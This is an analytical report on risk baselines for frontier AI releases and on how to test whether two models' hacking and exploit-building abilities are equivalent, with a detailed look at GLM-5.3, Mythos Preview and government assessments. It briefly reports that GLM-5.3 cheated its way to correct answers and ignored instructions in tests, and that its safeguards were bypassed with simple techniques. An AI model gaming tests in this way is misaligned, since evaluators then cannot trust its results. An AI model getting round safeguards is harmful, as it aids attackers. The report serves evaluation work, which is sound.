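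A fixed baseline also counts the same risk repeatedly. If ten developers each release a model of this kind and compare it with the world before AI, each will report an increase of at least 1.1 points. Their reports will add up to at least 11 points, although the true increase might be only slightly above one. Those reports wouldn't show which developer should have acted differently.

This argument is right about a single release if the models in the baseline will remain available whatever the developer does. That is a safe assumption for open-weight models that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker for a competitor's closed model, and weaker still for a model that a competitor has only announced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies include the systems they expect from competitors in their baselines, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects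 the others to.

It is harder to decide whether the baseline should include the developer's own earlier models. If their weights were published, those models can't be recalled, so they belong in the baseline for the next release. But the developer made them available itself. If one company made all ten releases in the example above, it would be responsible for the whole 159% increase, yet it could defend each release by comparing it with the one before. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects comparisons between a developer's current and previous open-weight releases as a "slippery slope". A sensible alternative is to compare the combined effect of a developer's releases over a year or two with what would have happened without any of them.

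Governments can make rules for every developer at once, pay for defences and negotiate with other countries, so they have some control over the risk from existing models. This makes a pre-AI comparison much more useful to them than to a company with one model to release.

### Estimating a world without AI

Nobody can observe 2026 without AI, so a pre-AI baseline has to come from an estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of making one, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks. They first choose a specific scenario, with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They then break the yearly damage into four factors:

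yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages worked. In an invented example, 50 groups make 20 attempts each a year, or 1,000 in all. If an attack has three stages, with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, then 5% of attempts succeed, or 50 a year. At $200,000 per success, the baseline is $10 million a year.

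The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), tries to add realistic numbers. It collects data for each scenario, such as ransomware against small companies, and organises the stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Its baseline is a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI or get no benefit from it. Because historical data are scarce, experts also give a most likely value and a range for each factor in a structured procedure. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

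To account for AI, experts estimate how each factor would change if a model reached a certain score on a relevant test. Suppose the new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success at the last stage from 25% to 40%. Then 8% of attempts succeed, and the yearly damage is $24 million, which is $14 million above the pre-AI baseline. The same equation can be used to calculate a post-AI baseline. If the best existing model would already lead to 1,400 attempts and a 38% chance at the last stage, the yearly damage without the new model is about $21.3 million, so the new model adds about $2.7 million.

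The method's great advantage is that people can argue about each number separately. If the model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, someone has to explain why. But the baseline will probably get harder to estimate over time, because recent incidents may already involve AI, while older ones come from before companies changed their software and defences. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that few data link actual harm to AI, which makes such models hard to check. In biology, they note that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit can be loose, since 20 years without an attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of about 14%.

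### Reporting both

One compromise is to report two numbers, one against a pre-AI baseline and one against a post-AI baseline. In the ten-release example this works well as a warning, because the post-AI figure stays at 10% while the pre-AI figure climbs from 10% to 159%. Reporting both also removes the ambiguity in Amazon's wording, and evaluators can often run an existing model through the same test as the new one.

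Results from two baselines are easy to act on when they agree. OpenAI had something close to this for gpt-oss. Its High threshold for biology meant comparing the model with the tools of 2021, and it also compared the model with a rival open-weight model. Both results supported release.

A new open-weight model with the same cyber abilities as GLM-5.3 would be a harder case. If Lambert is right about how capable GLM-5.3 is, the new model would show a very large increase in capability over 2021 and almost none over what people can already download. Reporting both numbers would show the disagreement but not settle which one should count, so a developer could stress whichever suited it. It would help to decide beforehand how to use each number. The pre-AI number should determine whether a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards and outside scrutiny, and the post-AI number should inform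 the narrower decision about what withholding this particular model would achieve.

Even then, there has to be a limit on total risk beyond which "only a little more" is no longer a good enough answer. Aviation has such limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have nothing comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

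Setting a limit on total risk would not be enough to bring the risk back down once it exceeds the limit. By then, most of the danger will come from models that are already out, and cancelling the next release may prevent only a tenth of a point. Reducing the total would take measures that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Those take time to build, so somebody has to start on them while each new release still seems to add little risk.

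## How to test whether two models are equally capable

To compare a new model with one that is already out, somebody has to know how capable the older one is, and the answer can depend heavily on the test. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published its own scores on two public tests of hacking ability. On CyberGym, where a model has to crash a program by using a known flaw, GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with 84.5% to 83.8%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in a browser's engine into as much control as it can, GLM-5.3 was well behind, with 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to Baptista and Chen.

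CyberGym had probably become too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which analyzed about fifteen cyber benchmarks, had already raised the suspicion that the benchmark was essentially saturated, meaning that the best models scored about as high as the test's defects allowed.

### Six kinds of evidence

There are six main kinds of evidence that one model is as capable as another. From weakest to strongest, they are a bare assertion, a developer's own score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), an independent benchmark that tests both models the same way, completion of a whole harmful task in simulation, a controlled trial with people, and documented real use. The stronger kinds are closer to actual harm, but they tend to be slower and more expensive to collect, and worse at telling two similar models apart.

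A claim that two models are equally capable shows only what someone believes or wants others to believe. It is mainly useful for naming a model that testers can then examine, as when Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 in June.

A developer's own score gives others a result to check and shows that the model can reach it in a set-up the developer chose, but comparing it with a score from elsewhere is risky. For example, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported 57.2% for the older Claude Mythos Preview in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai and CAISI ran their tests separately, so a difference in set-up could easily produce or hide a gap of three points.

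An independent benchmark that tests both models the same way can show which is better at its tasks and by roughly how much, but not whether doing those tasks is enough to carry out an attack, or whether attackers would get the same performance. Independent testers also disagree. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, got results that put Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 level with leading American models. A few weeks later, CAISI found it clearly behind them.

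An average score can also hide a model's failure to complete the final step of a task. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but did not reach the final step, running code of its own choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

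Simulations of a whole attack can reveal that kind of failure. The same two institutes tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access. Real networks may be much harder to attack, because this one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers had built in.

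A completed task also proves less if the model cheated. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it got some of its answers in those tests by cheating. Testers therefore have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

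Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This is good evidence that an open-weight model has this capability, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as any other model, because the demonstration didn't compare models.

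In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give people from the relevant group one model, another model or neither, and count how many complete the task. This measures uplift directly, which no benchmark can do. But the researchers usually have to use a harmless stand-in for the real task, and their volunteers may be less persistent than a real attacker. Trials are also small. With 50 people in each group and success rates of around 40%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is about 19 percentage points either way. Such a trial can easily detect a large uplift but has almost no chance of showing that two models are equal.

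Documented real use is the best evidence that people can do something with a model, but it is often poor evidence of how two models compare because nobody controls the conditions. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations, including companies that had used Mythos Preview to check their own software. Recorded serious flaws in the organisations' software were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for the companies using Mythos Preview came with up to $100 million in credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Results also varied between projects, and for the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

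A documented attack is the best evidence that outsiders have a capability, but a well-run independent benchmark, preferably backed by a simulation, is better evidence that their model is as capable as a particular new one.

### Why "no significant difference" does not prove equality

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and one of the closed models tested earlier completed it in six of ten. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%, so someone could truthfully describe the completion rates as "not significantly different", even though one model succeeded six times as often as the other. UK AISI and CAISI did not make this claim, and the average number of steps shows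 a clear gap.

A significance test starts from the assumption that the two models are equal and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. When there are few attempts or the results are noisy, the test will rarely reject that assumption, even if the models differ. If failing to reject it counted as proof of equality, a developer could make that outcome more likely by running fewer attempts.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ by at least some margin. The tester sets the margin before seeing any results, measures the difference, and calculates an interval of values compatible with the data. The models count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A small test produces a wide interval and fails, so anyone who wants to show equivalence has a reason to collect more data.

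Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview shows how much this matters. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410:

difference = 12.2% − 13.7% ≈ −1.5 points

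standard error = √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 2.3 points

95% interval = −1.5 ± 1.96 × 2.3 ≈ −6 to +3 points

An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference here, since two equal models would differ by this much or more about half the time. But if the tester had chosen a margin of 5 points, the test would not have shown that the two models are equivalent, because GLM-5.3 could be 6 points worse. Many statisticians would use a 90% interval instead, which corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly declaring two models equivalent when they differ by exactly the margin. That interval runs from −5.3 to +2.4 points, so the result still narrowly fails. It would have passed with a 7-point margin, but choosing that margin now would defeat the purpose of fixing one in advance.

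The test was too small to show whether the two models are within 5 points of each other, and its results don't show that GLM-5.3 is worse. Even if the models were exactly equal, a test with 410 attempts each would show that they are within 5 points only about 38% of the time, using the 90% interval. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 800 independent attempts per model.

Treating the 410 attempts as independent is optimistic, because they were repeated tries at the same 41 bugs, an average of ten per bug. A model that fails at a bug once will probably fail at it again. Mythos Preview's attempts at the same bug were far from independent in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), where it had three runs at each of 41 bugs. It reached full code execution at least once on 18 of them, typically in two runs out of three, and failed in every run on the other 23.

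This generally makes the interval wider. In the extreme case, all ten attempts at each bug would have the same result, and 410 attempts would provide no more information than 41. If the two models' results were also unrelated, GLM-5.3 could be anywhere from about 16 points worse to 13 points better. The true interval is presumably between that one and the one above. Since both models faced the same bugs, a better analysis would calculate the difference in success rate for each bug and base the interval on how much those 41 differences vary. This recovers some precision if both models tend to struggle with the same bugs.

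### How large a difference is small enough?

The margin should depend on what a difference would mean for an attacker. A model that succeeds in 13.7% of attempts needs about seven tries per success on average. A model that is 5 points worse needs between eleven and twelve. Given ten independent tries, they would succeed at least once with probabilities of

1 − 0.863^10 ≈ 77% and 1 − 0.913^10 ≈ 60%

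An attacker with plenty of money may hardly notice that a weaker model succeeds less often, since a few more tries make up for it. The difference matters more to someone who can afford only a handful of attempts, or who risks discovery with each one.

A margin in percentage points also works badly when success is rare. With a 5-point margin, a model that succeeds 1% of the time could pass as equivalent to one that succeeds 5% of the time. A ratio may be better. Drug regulators use one for generic medicines, which normally qualify only if the 90% confidence interval for how much of the drug reaches the blood lies between 80% and 125% of the original. GLM-5.3 would fail this rule on the exploit test more clearly than it failed the 5-point margin, because its success rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 120% of Mythos Preview's, even assuming the attempts were independent.

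A margin can also be too narrow to be useful. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. Since two official reports can differ by nearly 3 points on the same model and benchmark, requiring two models to score within 2 points of each other makes little sense unless a single team tests both in one set-up.

A developer may argue that releasing a new model adds little because GLM-5.3 is already out. To support that claim, the developer only has to show that GLM-5.3 is not much worse than the new model; it doesn't matter if GLM-5.3 is better. Statisticians call this one-sided comparison a non-inferiority test, and it needs somewhat less data than showing that neither model is much better than the other.

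### Conditions for a fair comparison

A narrow interval is of little use if the testers got the best out of only one of the models. Treating both models identically can still produce a badly misleading comparison. Lee and Brumley ran their models once without help and once with automatic coaching, which prompted a model to submit partial work or to carry on when it stopped early. At one intermediate stage of exploitation, the coaching raised the number of bugs that GPT-5.5 managed from 13 to 22 and cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. This turned a small lead for Gemini into a lead of almost three to one for GPT-5.5, although part of Gemini's drop came from connection failures that ended its runs early.

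Attackers will use whatever tools and prompts work best with their model. Equal elicitation should therefore mean that testers spend the same effort finding the best tools and prompts for each model, then compare the best results.

It is hard to give two models equal budgets, because a budget can be measured in turns, time or money. Lee and Brumley allowed 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They rejected a limit on cost because prices differ so much between providers, and a limit on time because some providers' servers are slower than others. A turn limit is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but attackers have to pay for their runs. A run with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average and one with Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 about $6.50, so the same money buys 31 runs with GLM-5.1. Those runs would have been little use, since GLM-5.1 never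 built a full exploit. But a model at that price that succeeded in 2% of independent attempts would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 31. It therefore helps to report success both per attempt and per dollar.

Comparing one model's best of three runs with another's single attempts would be meaningless, because the success rate depends on how attempts are counted. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 bugs (44%) when Lee and Brumley counted the best of three runs at each bug, but produced 56 exploits in 410 attempts (14%) when Anthropic counted every attempt.

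Testers have to turn off the safeguards on both models, because a refusal can look like ignorance, as it did when gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's biology questions. Anyone can try to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, but testers need the developer's cooperation to switch off the filters around a closed one. Without it, they would tend to underestimate the closed model and make the gap between the two look smaller than it is.

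The tasks should also be new to the models. If a model has seen the solution in training, its score partly reflects memory, a problem testers call contamination. ExploitBench uses published bugs that have write-ups, so it changed hidden values every time the grader ran. An answer with a fixed value copied into it would fail, and 429 submissions containing such values got no credit. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation entirely. They saw models using general techniques presumably learned from training data, much as a human expert would.

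Finally, the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. A test's real maximum can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws in that exploit benchmark can be exploited as the test requires, so a model that scores 60% may already be close to the maximum. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. The test was too hard to show any difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, so their identical scores don't show that they are equally capable.

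In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found two problems behind the disagreement. Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were too easy, with scores close to saturation. Some of the tests had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5, instead of the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April under the same name. On harder benchmarks, the April version was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

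### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 handles most of these problems well and describes its set-up in enough detail for others to criticise. CAISI downloaded the weights, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, and ran the model on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's or another company's service. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to be serving that version to its customers. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test.

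CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters and other system-level safeguards. All the models, including GLM-5.2, kept their trained-in refusals. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's score in the exploit test, since it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for them. Any refusals by the American models would have lowered their scores, so the real gap could be somewhat larger than the measured one.

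All the models used the same basic agent software. On ExploitBench, each model could use up to 300 messages per task. On some other tests, each could use up to a million weighted tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The weighted total was all of the output tokens, plus 23% of the new input tokens and 2% of the total input tokens. For example, a run that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 10 million, a million of them new, would use 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens.

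These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

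On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 is 35.8 points behind Mythos Preview, with standard errors of about one point on each score, so no reasonable margin would make them equivalent. The mathematics test would make them look equivalent, because all four models score close to full marks. Elicitation still affected scores on mathematics tests, which were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommended and CAISI used.

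To compare models across many tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams, provided that the exams are linked through shared questions or through students who took both. Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each task one number for its difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

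p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI set the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If a weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On a task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 53% of the time. CAISI used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall scale and fitted a separate scale for cyber.

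A single ability number assumes that if a task is harder for one model, it is harder for every model. In the table, however, GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at hacking puzzles but loses to it at building exploits. Two models could therefore get the same combined score even if one were much better at the capability that worries people. The number can also rest on very little evidence. The joint report placed Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, and warned that this widened its interval.

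CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar on the cyber scale to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on another measure it matched only the older Opus 4.5. CAISI drew 95% intervals in its charts but set no equivalence margin, so "similar" was a judgement rather than a test result.

The test also contradicted Z.ai's own ranking, which placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding based on standard benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built, it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. It was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench, compared with 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. The wider gap doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the public tests, since PortBench involves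 rewriting programs in another language and SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing bugs, but it shows why an availability claim shouldn't depend on public benchmarks that the developer picked.

### When better tools close the gap

CAISI gave every model the same general-purpose agent software and did no further training. Someone who spent months building tools for GLM-5.2 might get a lot more out of it. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (May 2026), the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo tested this idea with five open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.7. He used four versions of one well-known bug: the original code, a rewrite, a compiled program, and a disguised one.

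Every model recognised the original, which was evidently in the training data. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, most of the open models did much worse than Opus on the other versions. Iozzo then added a harness that organised the analysis into stages, which closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on all four versions. GLM-5, which is built on the same base model, did worse, so Iozzo credits the difference to Z.ai's later training.

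Iozzo's result is a reason not to read too much into a gap between two models in a standard set-up. But it isn't strong evidence that the models are equal, because Iozzo tested only one bug, ran each model ten times per version of it, and added a caveat about statistical significance. A model that succeeded in all ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

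Iozzo was also testing whether models could find a bug, which is different from building an exploit for one. Epoch AI thinks that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that its clearest advance was in exploiting them. Better tools have so far done less to help other models catch up at exploitation. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, the cost per run fell from $51 to $10 and the model got further on several bugs. But it built a full exploit for only one of the 41, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview without special tools.

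Testers could make a gap between two models' scores easier to interpret by reporting how the weaker model's score changed as they improved its tools. If the score was still rising when they stopped, it is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of that model.

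## Cyber evidence from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic expected language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might benefit first. It wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems "before models with similar capabilities become broadly available". Restricting the model made sense only if people without access to it could not already do what it did.

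Mythos Preview had found flaws that people had missed for years, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in a related system, FreeBSD. It was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on Firefox, it built 181 working exploits, compared with 2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What AISLE showed the small models

Within two days, the security firm AISLE replied that small, cheap models could already do much of this. Stanislav Fort, its founder and chief scientist, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested had detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Sceptics quoted the result widely. The Decoder called the line between frontier and public models "far more porous than Anthropic's messaging lets on", at least for finding flaws.

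But Fort had cut the faulty function out of FreeBSD and given it to each model by itself. He also told the models what the function was for and which value came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. Some of his prompts hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider. The models had no tools and answered in a single call. Most of the searching was already done, since the core of FreeBSD has about 7.5 million lines and the models saw only one function.

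The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler than the FreeBSD one, and even with this help, only one of the eight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, worked out all of it. Another model rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labeled the faulty OpenBSD code robust.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it. By a commenter's count in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, the six models that completed three runs on each version found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also wrongly reported one in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b judged both versions correctly in every run.

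False alarms matter little when somebody hands over one function and already knows the answer. They matter enormously in a search. Suppose a program has 35,000 files, of which 35 contain a serious flaw. A scanner that catches all 35, but also raises a false alarm on two thirds of the sound files, produces

35 + 2/3 × 34,965 ≈ 23,345 alarms

and only one in 667 is real. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be about 385 alarms and one in 11 would be real. The first figure is probably too pessimistic, because a function that used to contain a flaw looks more suspicious than ordinary code. Still, two scanners that both "find the bug" can differ this much in how useful they are.

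### Searching a whole program

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the narrowing helped. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the faulty function, with eight tries each time. On the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 picked out the right function and explained part of the problem in two tries, and no other model did so. Given only the function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did so in all eight tries, and the open-weight Qwen 3.6 Plus in six. On the whole OpenBSD file, none of the five models' 40 tries produced a completely correct answer.

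Judging a supplied piece of code is much easier than searching for it. But Semgrep's researchers also gave the models less help than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. They used a plain prompt, while Mythos Preview could run code and test its guesses. The failures show what these models do with little help, and a better system around them might get more out of them.

In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a scanner he built that gives every file in a program to a cheap model, asks for possible flaws, and has the model review its own findings several times. He first replayed the FreeBSD case with the whole 1,653-line file. This time gpt-oss-120b flagged the flaw in all three runs and raised no false alarm about it on the repaired version. He then scanned the whole FreeBSD core, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He checked the top 30 or 40 with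 the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs that nobody had reported, including a memory error about 26 years old. All of this, including the tests on other models, cost under $100.

This is much better evidence than the first test because nobody pointed the scanner to the flawed code. It shows that cheap models can find some old, undiscovered flaws in a large program. The full scan used a small closed model from OpenAI, but open-weight models also found the 26-year-old bug when Fort gave them the file containing it.

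It is less clear that the scanner would have led anyone to Mythos Preview's discoveries. For the FreeBSD flaw, the scanner would have had to detect it in its file, and the finding would then have had to rank among the top few dozen out of hundreds. Fort's whole-file tests left out the harder OpenBSD flaw, and he expects his scanner to miss most of the complicated bugs that AISLE's more elaborate system has found.

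All of this evidence concerns finding flaws. Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which protections were missing. They reasoned fluently, but none found the solution that Mythos Preview had used for the main obstacle. Several suggested other solutions, but nobody ran them. Fort acknowledges that exploitation may depend more on the best models, but argues that defenders need it less often than they need to find and fix flaws. That may be true, but the restriction was aimed at attackers, who do need to exploit flaws.

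The public benchmarks of early April were too easy to measure the gap in exploitation ability, as Anthropic later explained, but ExploitBench showed it clearly. Without human hints, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30, according to The Decoder, and none of the other models could achieve arbitrary code execution. In the spring of 2026, other models could already find many of the flaws, but there was hardly any evidence that they could exploit them as well as Mythos Preview did.

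Both companies had something to gain. Anthropic was advertising a product by describing how dangerous it was. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws with whichever models work best, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. Fort later published an essay called *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. But he also published his prompts, the false alarms and a list of caveats, so others could see what the eight-out-of-eight result meant.

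### Z.ai's warning about its own model

The next serious candidate came from the Chinese company Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. Because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, anyone with Z.ai's training methods and enough computing power could, in principle, have made a similar model.

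By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but is well behind at building exploits. GLM-5.3 also trailed in a timed test reported by Baptista and Chen, completing 105 attack-development tasks in two hours while Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. Mythos 5's lead grew with time, so a test with a short time limit would make the two look closer than they are.

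The company also tried the model on real software and counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were about 40 years old. Given AISLE's experience with false alarms, the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the vulnerabilities the projects' maintainers confirmed.

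*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai had vetted security partners evaluate the model during the two-week delay, then published the weights under a permissive licence. The delay was long enough to fix some flaws and warn people, but it can't protect anyone after the release, and the published model's safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

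### Six tests, several answers

Six organisations have published results for GLM-5.3. The US testing body CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment dated 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote that assessment in their own, dated 29 September. Epoch AI, the security firm Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute published results at the end of October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, covers the institute's findings. Three of the tests in this table used the same 41 browser-engine flaws from ExploitBench, as did part of Z.ai's testing.

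| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | Compared with | Has it caught up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Trigger known flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Yes |
| Z.ai, August | ExploitBench | 54.4%, or 8.70 of 16 points | Mythos 5: 78.0% | No |
| CAISI, September | ExploitBench, best of three tries | About 9.8 points | Other open-weight models | It leads them |
| Anthropic, September | ExploitBench flaws, 410 attempts | 50 full exploits | Mythos Preview: 56 | Nearly |
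| Irregular, October | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 completed at least once | Leading closed models | No |
| Japan's institute, October | ExploitBench, one try each | 8.34 points | Opus 4.8: 5.22 points | It is ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| Epoch AI, October | Attack current browsers using published fixes | All 6 Firefox releases, no success on Chrome | Nothing | The trial wasn't designed to tell |

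Much of the disagreement is about which model GLM-5.3 should be compared with. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, while Z.ai chose Mythos 5, released in June. On ExploitBench's 16-point scale, CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview works out to about 9.2, and Z.ai's score for Mythos 5 works out to about 12.5. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 in the Japanese institute's test and 8.70 in Z.ai's. The gap of half a point or so from Mythos Preview could easily come from the set-up, since the Japanese institute's and CAISI's scores for the same model, Opus 4.8, differ by nearly a point. The gap of almost four points from Mythos 5 is much harder to attribute to the set-up. These scores suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not with Mythos 5.

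CAISI's score of 9.8 for GLM-5.3 is slightly higher than Mythos Preview's, but it counts the best of three tries at each flaw, so it isn't comparable with the scores from single tries. The results for the most advanced stage of the test aren't comparable either, because GLM-5.3 had one try at each flaw and Mythos Preview had three. GLM-5.3 reached that stage on 8 of the 41 flaws when tested in Japan, and Mythos Preview reached it on 21 in the original study.

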